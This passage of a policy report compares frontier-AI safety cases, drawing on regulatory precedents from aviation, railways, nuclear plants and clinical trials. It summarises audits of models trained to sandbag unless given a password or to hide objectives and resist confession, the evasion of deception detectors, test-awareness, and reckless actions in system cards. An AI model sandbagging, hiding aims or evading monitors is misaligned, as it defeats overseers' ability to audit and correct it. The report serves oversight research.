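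The three conclusions are about what the model represents while it works, what the deployment lets it do, and what its training rewarded. One can be true while the others are false. For instance, a model might have learned to deceive but still be unable to get past the safeguards. A regulator therefore can't rank the sketches by how convincingly each supports the same claim. Grosse wrote that "none of the sketches presented here fully succeeds in addressing the sabotage risk."

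One precaution common to all the sketches is that the developer should not train the model on the features its safety case relies on. This matters especially for interpretability. If training penalises the model whenever a deception feature becomes active, the model may stop deceiving, or it may learn to deceive without activating the feature, and the detector would not flag anything in either case.

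### Detection rates in audits

Audits of models with deliberately planted problems have had mixed results. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes an early audit in which three of four teams found a hidden objective that Anthropic researchers had trained into a model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a later, harder task, in which a red team prepared five models for a blue team at AISI to examine. Two had learned to underperform on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password, and three were harmless. The red team also gave models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

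The blue team had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and apply deception probes. It classified one of the five models correctly, missing one of the sandbagging models and accusing all three harmless ones. The probes did better than methods that used only the models' outputs, and they correctly pointed to sandbagging in one model. But the odd habits set off false alarms, and the team found the probe results hard to interpret and trust.

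With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, the blue team got two of five right. Training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the sandbagging models' full performance. The same training sometimes improved harmless models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues recommend this kind of training for removing possible sandbagging, so it is more useful for a capability-limitation case than for a claim about the model's aims. They warn that one blue team and ten models, across a trial and a final game, are too small a sample to give a detection rate.

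Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of the language model Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, secret loyalty to a country or opposition to AI regulation. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. They then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each version 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as a success if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the hidden behaviour.

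With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%, and it did not look inside the model at all. It used a helper model to write many varied openings of text for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations gave a smaller benefit, and only on some models:

| Models under investigation | Effect of the internal tools on the agent's success |
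|---|---|
| Trained on documents, weaker training against confession | Rose from 40.2% to 46.9% on average |
| Trained on documents, stronger training against confession | Fell by 3.5 percentage points on average |
| Trained on conversations, stronger training against confession | Fell by 3.8 percentage points on average |

Internal tools did help in some cases. On one model that opposed AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, and 14 with an activation oracle, a model trained to describe activations in ordinary language. However, it succeeded in 15 runs with each of two tools that used only the model's outputs.

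Steering a model towards honesty also misled the agent, because it often made the model admit to misalignment it did not have. The agent's overall success with that tool fell to 22.3%. In another case, the autoencoder found features about the format of competitive programming problems, a strong clue that the model cheated on coding tests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles and coding.

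These figures do not give a regulator the *d* and *f* of the formula. Every model had a hidden behaviour and the agent started with that information, so the benchmark did not measure how often it would wrongly flag a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that faults added by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than faults that develop more diffusely, and that agents might do better with further work on the tools. Still, average success across tools ranged from 51.3% on the easiest group of models to 22.2% on the hardest, so a developer that reported only the easiest group would show a success rate more than twice the rate on the hardest.

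### Internal inspection in published safety reports

Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on Claude Opus 4 was one of the first real safety cases about misalignment. In it, Anthropic was "moderately confident" that the model had no consistent, coherent dangerous goals. *Summary and comments on Anthropic's pilot sabotage risk* points out that the report used no interpretability methods to inspect the model's internals. According to Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Bowman, the work took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and identified nine representative routes to catastrophic harm. In *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, Bowman (2025) reported that separate arguments from capability, alignment and control had proved inadequate for current models.

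Internal evidence had a larger role in Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the documents it publishes about each new model. For Claude Mythos Preview, the company looked in the activations for signs that the model had detected a possible test without mentioning it in its output. It then suppressed those signs to see whether the model's behaviour changed, as Yalvaçer explains in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*. Deceptive behaviour increased more than it did in other recent models. This suggests that some of the model's good behaviour in tests depended on detecting that it might be in one, which a reviewer could not have learned from the behavioural results alone.

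In the system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions while pursuing a user's goal, and that its internals indicated it was aware the actions were transgressive. This makes it less likely that the model misunderstood the rules. It doesn't show that the model wanted to cause harm, because the goal came from the user.

In both system cards, internal inspection helped by giving Anthropic reasons to doubt reassuring explanations of the models' behaviour. A safety case based on interpretability needs an inspection that finds no problems to justify confidence in the model, and the published detection rates do not yet support that inference.

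Outside reviewers also need more access for this work than they usually get. METR, an independent evaluator that reviewed the pilot report, received an unredacted copy, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and sample data from earlier alignment assessments. A reviewer can use this material to check the company's reasoning, but running a new probe requires access to the model's activations. The AI Security Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* notes that the more promising methods require deeper access to a model than external evaluators often have.

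### The three kinds of case compared

| | Capability-limitation case | Control-based case | Interpretability-based case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object of the claim | What the model is able to do | What can happen in the whole deployment, including safeguards, staff and users | What the model aims to do |
| Main evidence | The model fails proxy tasks despite strong efforts to draw out its abilities | The safeguards hold when a red team attacks them | Inspection finds no harmful aims, using a method with a known record on planted problems |
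| Load-bearing assumption | The tests reveal everything relevant that the model can do | The red team is better at finding weaknesses than the model or its misusers, and the weights stay secure | A method that finds planted problems would also find one that arose in ordinary training |
| Likely failure | Someone gets more out of the model than the testers did, or the model failed on purpose | The red team missed a weakness, reviewers became careless, or someone stole the weights | The harmful aim takes a form that the method does not detect |
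| What makes the case expire | A more capable model, or a better way of using the same one | A new kind of attack, a more capable model, or a change in the safeguards or permitted uses | Further training, especially training on the signals that the detector uses |
| Access a reviewer needs | The model without its safeguards, with permission to train it | The design of the safeguards, red-team records, incident logs and security arrangements, with permission to run new tests | The weights and activations, the detection tools, and models with planted problems that the reviewer does not know in advance |

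## A risk threshold, a reference or a safety function as the standard

A regulator who wants to know whether two unlike safety cases are "equally adequate" may be asking any of four questions:

1. Does each case meet a fixed standard?
2. Is each system at least as safe as a reference that the regulator already accepts?
3. Do the two systems carry the same risk?
4. Does the evidence support both cases equally well?

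Strictly speaking, a safety case is adequate if it meets the regulator's standard, whether or not any other case does. An equivalence test compares a system with a reference. Judgments of equal risk or equal support compare the two cases with each other.

The answers can differ. For example, suppose a regulator will tolerate a yearly chance of 10 in 100,000 that a model contributes to a certain kind of disaster, and has already accepted a reference model whose chance is 5 in 100,000.

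| Estimated risk per 100,000 | Evidence | Both within the limit of 10? | Both as safe as the reference? | Equal risk? | Equally well supported? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1, B: 8 | Similar quality | Yes | No, only A | No | Yes |
| A: 4, B: 4 | A ran long trials, B asked one expert | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| A: 20, B: 20 | Similar quality | No | No | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, both cases are adequate, although B's model carries eight times the risk. A regulator whose job is to enforce the limit has no reason to refuse B. In the second row, the two estimates agree, but B's could easily be wrong, so a regulator who wants to be confident about the true risk might accept only A. In the third row, the cases match in every respect, but neither should pass.

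A reference can also mislead, since matching it shows adequacy only if the reference itself is adequate. Suppose the regulator later finds that the reference model's risk is really 20 in 100,000. A developer that had matched it would pass an equivalence test and still be at twice the limit.

The most useful meaning of "equally adequate" is that both cases meet the same standard, each with enough support. A regulator seldom needs the two risks to be equal. Requiring that would mean holding B to whatever level of risk A happened to achieve, or telling A that it had been too careful. Regulators in other industries have written the standard as a limit on risk, a comparison with something already accepted, or a function that the design has to fulfil.

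### A limit on risk: air traffic

Air traffic authorities sometimes justify the minimum distances they set between aircraft with a target level of safety, which is a maximum accident rate. The FAA's *Separation Standards Working Group Final Report* (2006), by advisers to the American aviation regulator, traces the idea to the late 1950s, when the British Air Registration Board had to decide whether to approve an automatic landing system for passenger aircraft. The Board studied nearly twenty landing accidents and found that airlines were having about one accident per million landings. It reasoned that a new system should improve on that record and must not worsen it. It therefore asked for a predicted failure rate of at most one in ten million landings, and assumed that every failure would be fatal.

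Later studies compared the figure with other risks. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, looked at deaths in manufacturing, on railways and on roads, and at death rates in the general population. It arrived at a target of one to six fatal accidents per 10 million flying hours, to be divided among mechanical failures, collisions and other causes.

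In 1954, the airlines' association chose to space parallel tracks over the North Atlantic 120 miles apart, because a four-engined propeller aircraft flying at right angles to its course would cover that distance in half an hour. In the 1970s, British and American officials and the pilots' federation tried to establish whether 90 miles would be safe. They had no collisions there to count, and after months of discussion they settled on a mathematical model of collision risk. They aimed for a tenth of the accident rate of all aircraft everywhere, but could agree only on a range of 0.45 to 1.2 collision accidents per 10 million flying hours. They also knew that many of the model's inputs were unproven.

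ICAO's guidance also allows the authority to compare the proposed system with a similar one that it already considers safe enough. One criterion for similarity is that the new system must not put aircraft closer together, but ICAO permits trade-offs, such as closer spacing in return for more accurate navigation. The FAA's advisers concluded that comparison suits small changes, and that a system radically different from any existing one needs to be evaluated against a threshold.

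Both methods have worked in practice. When the FAA cut the spacing on final approach from 3 nautical miles to 2.5, it mostly relied on comparison. Pilots landing by sight were already flying closer than 3 miles behind large aircraft without wake problems, and most other hazards were no worse at the shorter distance.

For simultaneous landings on parallel runways, the FAA used a threshold. The main danger is a blunder, in which one aircraft suddenly turns towards the other's path. Pilots had flown such approaches for more than forty years, but the FAA had no official data on how often blunders happened or what caused them. Officials decided that the system had to cope with a 30-degree turn by a pilot who does not respond to instructions. The FAA then combined mathematical analysis, real-time simulations and demonstration flights. It eventually allowed simultaneous landings on runways 3,400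 feet apart, down from 4,300, with a new monitoring system.

The calculation therefore depended on an assumed blunder, which officials had chosen because they lacked data. A threshold makes such choices easier to see, because the analyst has to write them down, but it does not remove them. The Air Registration Board knew that its numbers were a poor guide to the absolute safety of landings, and valued them for comparing designs.

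### What a threshold would need for frontier AI

Frontier AI lacks the accident statistics that the Air Registration Board started from. A regulator could still choose a number, since ICAO drew partly on risks outside aviation, but showing that a model meets it would be difficult. Buhl and colleagues' sketch uses a yearly limit of one in ten million. A developer would need about 30 million years of operation without a disaster to support that limit with 95% confidence from experience alone.

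Air navigation providers have a milder version of this problem. Serious accidents are so rare that providers track other events instead, according to *Air Navigation Safety Performance* (2026), published by their trade association, CANSO. They count how often aircraft come too close together, stray onto a runway or leave their assigned altitude. An AI regulator could likewise count successful jailbreaks, or actions that a monitor stopped at the last moment.

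These counts would be useful for spotting deterioration, but they are harder to turn into a rate of disasters. Two aircraft must come too close together before they can collide, but nobody has shown that an AI catastrophe would follow a series of smaller incidents of the kind developers record. The rate may also change abruptly, because a criminal who finds a way past the safeguards can publish the method, and thousands of others can use it the next day.

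The regulator would also have to choose a unit for the limit. Air traffic authorities count accidents per flying hour, and nuclear regulators count events per plant-year. For a language model, the limit could apply to each request, each user or each year of operation. If two developers' models carry the same risk per request but one handles a hundred times as many requests, a per-request limit treats them as equal, even though the busier model exposes the public to a hundred times the yearly risk. Under a yearly limit, the busier model might fail while the other passes.

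A regulator can still use a threshold to expose a bad argument, for instance when a developer's own assumptions imply a risk above the limit. But it can't at present treat a calculated figure below the limit as a measurement of the risk.

### Comparison with an accepted system: European railways

A company that makes a significant change to a railway in the European Union can show that the risk is acceptable in three ways. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) lets it apply codes of practice, compare the system with a similar one, or estimate the risk explicitly. The company chooses one or more of these methods, and an independent assessor checks the work but may not dictate the choice. *Code of practice*, a web page by the EU's railway agency (ERA), records a 2015 update to the regulation, but the details below are from the 2013 text.

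A code of practice is a written set of rules for controlling particular hazards. It must be relevant to the hazards in question, open to the assessor's inspection, and either widely recognised in the railway industry or justified to the assessor by the company. If the company follows such a code, the risks the code covers count as acceptable and need no further analysis. A company that departs from the code has to show that its alternative is at least as safe.

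To use another system as a reference, the company has to show that the reference meets four conditions:

- It has already proved acceptably safe in use, and would still qualify for approval today in the country where the company wants to make the change.
- It has similar functions and interfaces.
- It runs under similar operational conditions.
- It runs in a similar environment.

The reference has to be a system that would still qualify for approval. A company can't use an old signalling system to justify a new one if the old system no longer meets current standards, even if it has a good record. If the new system differs from a valid reference, the company has to show that the new system is at least as safe or add safety measures.

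When neither a code nor a reference covers a hazard, the company estimates the risk directly, in numbers or in words. If a technical system's failure could lead directly to a catastrophe, the company need not reduce the risk further when the rate is at most one failure per billion operating hours. A single unit running continuously would take about 114,000 years to reach that many hours. Engineers can calculate such a rate from the known failure rates of parts, but a language model has no parts of that kind.

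The European railway regulation treats all three routes as sufficient, but it doesn't require them to leave the same risk. A company that follows a code may never calculate its risk, while another may have to defend an estimate component by component. Once a company has completed the process, the regulation also bars the national safety authority from asking for more checks on certain equipment unless the authority can demonstrate a substantial safety risk. That arrangement makes sense where authorities know the technology well, but an AI regulator that depends on the developer for most of its information would have trouble demonstrating a risk before it had run the extra checks.

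### The missing reference

No frontier model comfortably meets the four railway conditions. The first is the hardest, because developers replace their models too quickly to build a long record. Suppose a model has been in public use for a year without contributing to a catastrophe. At 95% confidence, that record on its own rules out only a yearly chance above 95%. The developer may have good reasons to believe the true chance is tiny, but those reasons come from its tests and arguments, so the reference is no better proven than the safety case behind it.

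A reference can also stop qualifying, for the same reasons a safety case expires. Under the railway rule, the regulator would have to ask whether it would still approve the old model today before comparing anything with it.

The conditions on function and use create another difficulty for unlike cases. A model with a capability-limitation case and a model with a control-based case may do the same work for customers and still differ in the respect that matters, because only the second is capable of the harm. A published model and a model that runs only on its developer's servers also operate under very different conditions. In both situations the regulator could still use the reference for comparison, but the developer would have to justify every difference some other way, and those differences make up most of the safety case.

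A reference is most useful when a developer makes a small update to its own model without changing the safeguards, users or permitted uses. This fits the FAA working group's advice on small changes. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI has a related idea, the safe reference model.

Most new frontier models are then left with explicit risk estimation, for which the railway regulation sets a demanding condition. The results must be accurate enough to support a decision, so minor changes in the assumptions must not lead to significantly different safety requirements. The formula for scheming from Balesni and colleagues multiplies three probabilities. If a developer puts each at 10%, the chance of harm is 0.1%. If each is really 20%, the chance is 0.8%, eight times as much. Nobody can yet tell 10% from 20% on such questions, and a regulator could reasonably reject any case whose conclusion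 depends on that difference.

### A function that any design may fulfil: nuclear containment

Regulators can also specify what a safety feature must achieve and let each applicant decide how. The clearest precedent comes from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had to decide how to regulate reactors without a conventional containment building.

Light-water reactors, for which the NRC developed most of its rules, have three main barriers between the radioactive material and the public. Metal cladding surrounds the fuel, the cooling system forms a closed pressure boundary, and a containment structure encloses both. The NRC limits how much the containment structure may leak, based on the radiation dose that people outside could receive after an accident.

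Some other reactors keep most of the radioactive material inside the fuel. In the Xe-100, a gas-cooled reactor, layers of coating surround each small kernel of uranium fuel. The NRC lists the kernels, the coatings, the material that holds the coated particles together and the boundary around the helium coolant as the plant's "functional containment". The term means "a barrier, or a set of barriers taken together", that effectively limits the movement of radioactive material into the environment. *Functional Containment Performance Criteria for Non-Light-Water-Reactors* (2018) explains how NRC staff proposed to judge such designs.

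The commissioners had said in 1993 that they were open to the idea, but in 2003 they rejected a staff recommendation about the requirement for a pressure-retaining building because they had too little information to decide whether a different kind would do. They told the staff to work out with designers and other experts what the barriers had to achieve. They refused to accept an alternative before anyone had defined the function well enough to test it.

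Under the 2018 proposal, the designer first lists the events that could happen at the plant and sorts them by frequency. Each group has a limit on its consequences, which is stricter for more frequent events. The designer then works out which barriers keep the consequences within the limit and sets requirements for each barrier accordingly. The building may not have to hold the material in if the fuel and other barriers do, but otherwise it becomes part of the functional containment and has to meet requirements of its own.

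The NRC staff's more detailed *Functional Containment Performance Criteria* gives the frequencies for each group of events. Anticipated events happen more often than about once in 100 plant-years. Design-basis events, which a single plant should not expect but a whole fleet might see, fall between once in 100 and once in 10,000 plant-years. The rarest group extends down to about once in 10 million plant-years. For one set of accidents, the designer must show that a person at the site boundary would receive less than a fixed dose, for example 25 rem over the worst two hours, even if only safety-related equipment is available.

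A designer can use this method only if research and testing have provided enough data on how the fuel behaves in normal and abnormal conditions. The designer must also be able to model how radioactive material would pass through every barrier and along every route to the outside. The accidents analyzed must be severe enough to cover the worst cases and the uncertainties of the design. The staff also wanted to confirm that no design relied only on a single element.

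The approach has now supported a real application. On 9 November 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for four Xe-100 reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas. It was the first for a high-temperature gas-cooled reactor in the United States in nearly 60 years, according to World Nuclear News' *US issues landmark construction permit for Texas SMR plant* (2026). Joule Post's *NRC Grants Xe-100 Construction Permit for 320 MW Dow Plant* (2026) points out that the owners still need an operating licence from the NRC before they can load fuel.

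### Equivalent level of safety in aviation

Aviation authorities apply a similar idea to individual rules. Under the FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2010), an aircraft maker that can't comply literally with a certification rule may ask for a finding of "equivalent level of safety". The FAA grants it if compensating factors provide the safety the rule was meant to ensure.

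The same reasoning applies outside aircraft certification, to obstacles near airports. The FAA's working group describes hills, buildings and trees that break the clearance rules at airports where pilots have landed safely for years. Operations experts judged many of these obstacles harmless, and airports often added lights or made other improvements to compensate.

For an aircraft, the FAA publishes its reasoning in a memorandum. The memorandum has to name the rule, describe the feature that doesn't comply, list the design changes, limits or equipment that compensate for it, and explain why the result is as safe as the rule intended. It also records which of the compensating features the operator has to maintain. Later applicants can read it, which makes it harder for the FAA to be generous to one company and strict with the next.

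The same procedures distinguish an equivalence finding from two other decisions. An exemption lets a product depart from a rule, temporarily or permanently. A special condition is a new requirement that the FAA writes when a design is so novel that the existing rules don't cover it adequately. Similarly, if an AI regulator approves a model because a rule seems excessive, or because no rule covers the danger, it should not call the decision a finding of equivalence.

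Under the FAA's *Equivalent level of safety* (2020), an applicant for a commercial space launch must show "clearly and convincingly" that an alternative is as safe as the requirement it replaces. The FAA doesn't accept alternatives to most of its basic launch safety criteria, which include limits on the risk to the public, so an applicant can change its methods but must still meet those limits. This is a good model for combining two kinds of standard, with a fixed limit for everyone and freedom in how to meet it.

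Applicants can use such a route only if the regulator provides one. The FAA once required aircraft makers to evaluate faults in fuel tank systems and gave them no way to offer an equivalent. It had to amend the rule to allow one, as its *Equivalent Safety Provisions for Fuel Tank System Fault Tolerance Evaluations (SFAR 88)* (2002) records.

### Agreeing on the function for frontier AI

A safety function is the most promising standard for comparing very different safety cases, because it doesn't favour any one design. Suppose the function is to keep criminals from getting serious help with cyberattacks from the model. A model that doesn't know enough to help could fulfil it, and so could a capable model with strong safeguards.

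An equivalence finding like the FAA's could work for individual rules. For example, a rule might require developers to protect their models' weights against theft by criminal groups. A developer with weaker security might argue that its model would be no use to a thief. The regulator would record the purpose of the rule, the developer's failure to comply, the test results that compensate for it, and the conditions on which the finding depends, such as repeating the tests if the developer trains the model further. The finding would cover only the harms in those tests, and a thief might want the model for something else.

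However, people disagree about what the functions are. "Serious help" could mean making a novice as good as an apprentice, or saving a state's hackers a week of work. Some would count only help that an attacker couldn't get from another public model, while others would count all of it. A control-based case can therefore pass under one definition and fail under another, even if the safeguards are the same.

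The disagreement over how to define the safety function is greater for scheming. If the function is to prevent a model from causing harm, good safeguards may be enough even when the model has harmful aims, but if it is to ensure that the model has no such aims, a control-based case doesn't address it at all. By choosing between these definitions, a regulator largely decides which kind of developer will succeed.

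AI regulators also have no common unit for the failure of a capability test, a monitor and an interpretability tool. The NRC can express the failure of any barrier, from a ceramic coating to a concrete wall, as a radiation dose. Nor could AI regulators say that researchers understand a frontier model well enough to trace every route to harm, a level of understanding the NRC's staff expected for radioactive material. AI regulators are closer to the position of the commissioners in 2003, who wanted a better definition of the function and better data before accepting a substitute.

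The NRC's rule against relying on a single element could also affect the comparison. A case based only on capability limits has one barrier, the model's lack of ability, so under this rule the developer would also need some safeguards, however good its test results were. A regulator may want this but should say so, because it adds a requirement that the other developer may already meet by design.

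### What "at least as safe" means exactly

The railway regulation and the FAA's equivalence findings require a new system to be at least as safe as something else, but neither specifies what difference is too small to matter. Clinical trials have a precise version of this requirement, the non-inferiority test.

Researchers use it when a good treatment already exists and a new one has some other advantage, such as fewer side effects. They want to know that the new treatment isn't much worse. Let *N* be the chance of a bad outcome with the new treatment and *R* the chance with the reference treatment. Before the trial starts, the researchers choose a margin *M*, the largest increase in bad outcomes that they would accept. They call the new treatment non-inferior only if the trial gives good grounds to conclude that

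*N* − *R* < *M*

In practice, they calculate a 95% confidence interval for the difference, and the whole interval has to lie below the margin. Suppose 10% of 1,000 patients on the reference treatment have a bad outcome, and 11% of 1,000 on the new one. The interval runs from about −1.7 to 3.7 percentage points. With a margin of 3 points, the new treatment fails because it might be 3.7 points worse. With 4,000 patients in each group and the same percentages, the upper end falls to about 2.3 points and the treatment passes.

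An ordinary significance test would find no clear difference between the treatments in either trial. With safety cases, a developer could similarly run a small comparison, find no significant difference and mistakenly announce that its model is as safe as the reference. Smaller trials are less likely to detect a difference, so developers would have an incentive to run them. A non-inferiority test reverses this incentive, because a small trial gives a wide confidence interval and the new treatment fails.

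A test of strict equivalence requires the difference between a treatment and the reference to lie between −*M* and *M*, so a treatment much better than the reference would fail. Regulators who care about safety have little use for such a test, which is another reason not to ask whether two developers' risks are equal.

Read literally, "at least the same safety level" sets the margin at zero. A new system that is just as safe as the reference would pass such a test only about one time in forty, however large the trial. A regulator who adopts the phrase therefore has to allow some positive margin or accept the claim based on an engineering argument. If the regulator doesn't state a margin, each reviewer will apply one without saying so.

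The margin must also be smaller than the benefit of the reference. If a drug cuts deaths from 15% to 10%, a margin of 5 points would allow a new drug that does nothing. Similarly, if volunteers succeed at a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task 8% of the time without the reference safeguards and 5% of the time with them, a margin of 3 points would allow a developer to have no safeguards.

Such an experiment could put a capability-limitation case and a control-based case on the same scale. The regulator would recruit volunteers at random, give each one of the two systems or the reference, with every safeguard in place, and count how many complete the task. A failure would count the same whether the model lacked the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer. If 5% of volunteers succeeded with both the reference and the new system, and the margin was 2 percentage points, the regulator would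 need about 900 volunteers for each system.

Rarer outcomes require many more volunteers. If the success rate were 0.1% and the regulator allowed the same proportional increase, it would need about 48,000 volunteers per system. The regulator could use an easier task to make success more common, but would then need evidence that the systems rank in the same order on the dangerous one. It would also learn little from volunteers about the risk from a well-funded state, and nothing about the risk from a model that schemes for its own ends.

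Even a large, well-run trial shows only that the new system is not much worse than the reference. The regulator still needs independent grounds for accepting the reference, and should revisit them for each new system. Otherwise small permitted losses can add up, a known problem with medical devices.

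## Comparing two cases by risk and confidence

A trial with volunteers can measure only some of the risks from a frontier model, so a regulator will often have to compare the developers' estimates. Suppose developer A is 95% confident that the yearly chance of a particular disaster is at most 0.001%, and developer B is 99% confident that it is at most 1%. A's estimate makes its system look a thousand times safer, but A is less confident in it, and neither developer has said how bad things could be if its estimate is wrong.

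Confidence is the degree of belief that a claim is true, written as a probability. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, give the example of a weather forecaster whose past predictions of sun were wrong one time in 20. The forecaster can be 95% confident in a new prediction of sun, a figure that describes the forecasting rather than the weather. A developer can make a very strong safety claim with less confidence or a weaker one with more, so a regulator can't directly compare the risk figures of two developers who choose differently.

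### A bound that assumes the worst

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, found a way to combine a claim and the confidence behind it in one number. Let *P* be the true chance of harm, which nobody knows. The developer says only that it is confident to degree 1 − *x* that *P* is at most *y*, so *x* is its doubt. The regulator fills in everything else as pessimistically as possible:

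1. If the claim is true, which has probability 1 − *x*, the chance of harm is as high as the claim allows, so *P* equals *y*.
2. If the claim is false, which has probability *x*, harm is certain, so *P* equals 1.

The overall chance of harm is then at most

(1 − *x*)*y* + *x* = *x* + *y* − *xy*

This is a conservative bound, an upper limit on the chance of harm calculated by assuming the worst wherever the argument might be wrong. For A, *x* is 0.05 and *y* is 0.00001, so the bound is about 5%. For B, both are 0.01, so the bound is about 2%, and B gives stronger assurance even though A claims a lower risk.

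Nearly all of A's 5% bound comes from doubt. If A lowered its claimed risk to zero without becoming more confident, the bound would still be 5%. The formula treats *x* and *y* alike, but in practice the doubt is usually much larger than the claimed risk, so a developer gains more by making its argument more reliable than by lowering the risk it claims.

The bound on risk can never be lower than the doubt about the argument, so very low risk limits are extremely hard to meet. Buhl and colleagues' sketch has a yearly limit of one in ten million. To meet it on these terms, a developer would have to be more than 99.99999% confident in its whole argument, including the expert opinions and the forecast.

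The same problem came up in the early 1990s, when Britain licensed the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. The software in its main protection system was supposed to fail at most once in every 10,000 times the plant needed it to act. Experts could not agree that the evidence for this figure was strong enough. A review of the whole plant then found that one failure in 1,000 would be acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system backed up the software. The regulators accepted this, and later testing supported the revised figure with high confidence.

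Bishop and colleagues recall that some of the reasoning at the time was roughly that being fairly sure of one in 10,000 made it safe to treat one in 1,000 as the true figure. By their formula, that is justified only if one is at least 99.91% sure of the one in 10,000 figure. Nobody could say clearly how confident the assessors had been, or how confident the regulator needed to be. Google DeepMind's case for Gemini 2.5 Pro had a similar gap. According to *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, the company neither analysed how much confidence its claims needed nor explained why its remaining doubts were acceptable.

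### What can bring the bound down

It is harsh to assume certain disaster whenever an argument fails. If A's capability tests were misleading, its model might be able to help an attacker, but somebody would still have to try the attack and succeed. A developer can account for this by supporting a second, weaker claim about what happens if the first is false. Strigini (2025) gives the example of an engineer who is 90% confident that the chance of an accident is one in ten million, and who can show that it is at most one in 100 if that figure is wrong. The overall chance is then about one in 1,000. That is 10,000 times worse than the first claim, but 100 times better than the one-in-ten bound that applies without the second. Strigini points out that safety analyses often contain unused material that could support such claims.

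If *w* is the highest chance of harm when the main claim is false, the bound becomes (1 − *x*)*y* + *xw*. If A could show that its monitoring would hold the yearly chance of harm to 2% even if the model turned out to be capable, its bound would fall from 5% to about 0.1%, well below B's. The regulator should therefore ask both developers for a backup claim like this before ranking the two cases. The 2% needs its own support, because any doubt about it raises the bound again.

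Safe operation also helps, because a system that has worked at least once is not certain to fail. Bishop and colleagues consider an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on at most 0.05% of demands. Before the system has run, the bound is about 1.05%. It falls to 0.085% after 10 demands without a failure and to 0.057% after 50. But it never drops below 0.05%, because the expert has said nothing about how likely a lower figure is.

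This method can reverse the ranking of A and B. After one year without a disaster, their bounds are close, at about 1.3% for A and 1.2% for B. After five years, they are about 0.35% and 1.07%. This assumes that every year is a fair trial of the same system, but a frontier developer will probably have replaced its model long before then.

A might try to build a record faster by counting each request as a demand. It would then have to show that those requests were representative of real use, including the rare requests that could lead to disaster, and that it would have noticed any failure. The regulator also can't turn a bound for one request into a yearly figure by treating each request as an independent risk. A's 5% doubt is about whether its argument is right, and an argument that is right for one request is right for the next. Bishop and colleagues warn that each measure needs its own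 worst case.

When a test finds a failure, a developer may want to fix the fault and start counting again from zero. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), it is more conservative to keep the failure on the record and assume the fix has not changed the system's reliability. A regulator could treat a patched jailbreak in a control-based case the same way.

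The bound can fall below the developer's original figure if the expert gives some probability to the system having no faults. Bishop and colleagues think experts would find it easier to judge this probability for a simple system than to judge a tiny failure rate for a complex one. That may favour capability-limitation cases. A reviewer might accept that there is a fair chance a weak model cannot do the harm, but would be unlikely to say that a monitor, a team of human reviewers and a set of account checks might be perfect.

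### Two lines of argument

A developer can also reduce doubt by supporting the same claim in two ways. For example, to support a claim that criminals will not get serious help from its model, it could offer both capability tests and a trial of its safeguards. If each argument leaves 5% doubt, and the reasons for doubt are unrelated, the chance that both fail is 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%.

However, the two lines may share a weakness. Suppose two of the five percentage points of doubt in each line have the same cause, such as the developer testing a different version of the model from the one it will release. That problem would make both lines fail together, so the joint doubt is at least 2%. The other three points in each line add about 0.1%, which brings the total to about 2.1%, more than eight times the figure for independent lines.

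In a safety case about scheming, two lines of argument could fail for the same reason. For example, a model that recognises tests could mislead both the capability tests and the trial of the safeguards. If a developer reports only that it has 95% confidence in each argument, the regulator can't calculate the chance that both are wrong.

Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), in *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, define independent arguments as ones that each give 90% confidence in a claim and together give 99%. They think real arguments are unlikely to meet this definition, but still see a good reason to add a second argument, because more evidence of the same kind soon stops helping. If a system handles 4,603 test demands without failing, an engineer can be 99% confident that it fails less than once in 1,000 demands, provided the tests represent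 real use. If the engineer is only 99% sure that they do, the total doubt rises from 1% to about 2%. Further tests would reduce only the original 1%.

Bloomfield and Littlewood also describe a study of how physicists estimated constants such as the speed of light. For more than a century, physicists were overconfident about the accuracy of their estimates, even though many groups were checking each other's work.

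Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, modelled a safety case with two lines of evidence, a test of the running software and a mathematical check that the program meets its specification. In a reasonably plausible example, adding the check cut the doubt to a third. But both lines depended on the specification. If it was wrong, a faulty program could pass the check, and the testers might not recognise a failure.

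They also found that a second line can lower confidence even when its result is entirely favourable. An invented example shows how this might happen with a frontier model. Before testing, a regulator thinks the model is as likely to be dangerous as safe, and sees a 5% chance that the testers received a weaker model by mistake. The weaker model would pass any test. If the testers have the right model, it always passes the capability test if it is safe and passes 1% of the time if it is dangerous. After a pass, the regulator puts the probability that the model is dangerous at about 5.6%.

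The testers then scan the internals of the same copy with a tool that clears 20% of safe models and 5% of dangerous ones. The scan finds nothing, which on its own favours safety by four to one. But a clean scan is unusual even for a safe model, and it is exactly what the testers would see if they had the wrong copy, so the regulator's doubt rises to about 17%. Littlewood and Wright take no position on whether favourable evidence increases doubt in this way when real experts judge real systems. A regulator can at least ask whether both lines of evidence relied on the same copy of the model, the same test environment or the same team.

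### Adding up confidence across a whole case

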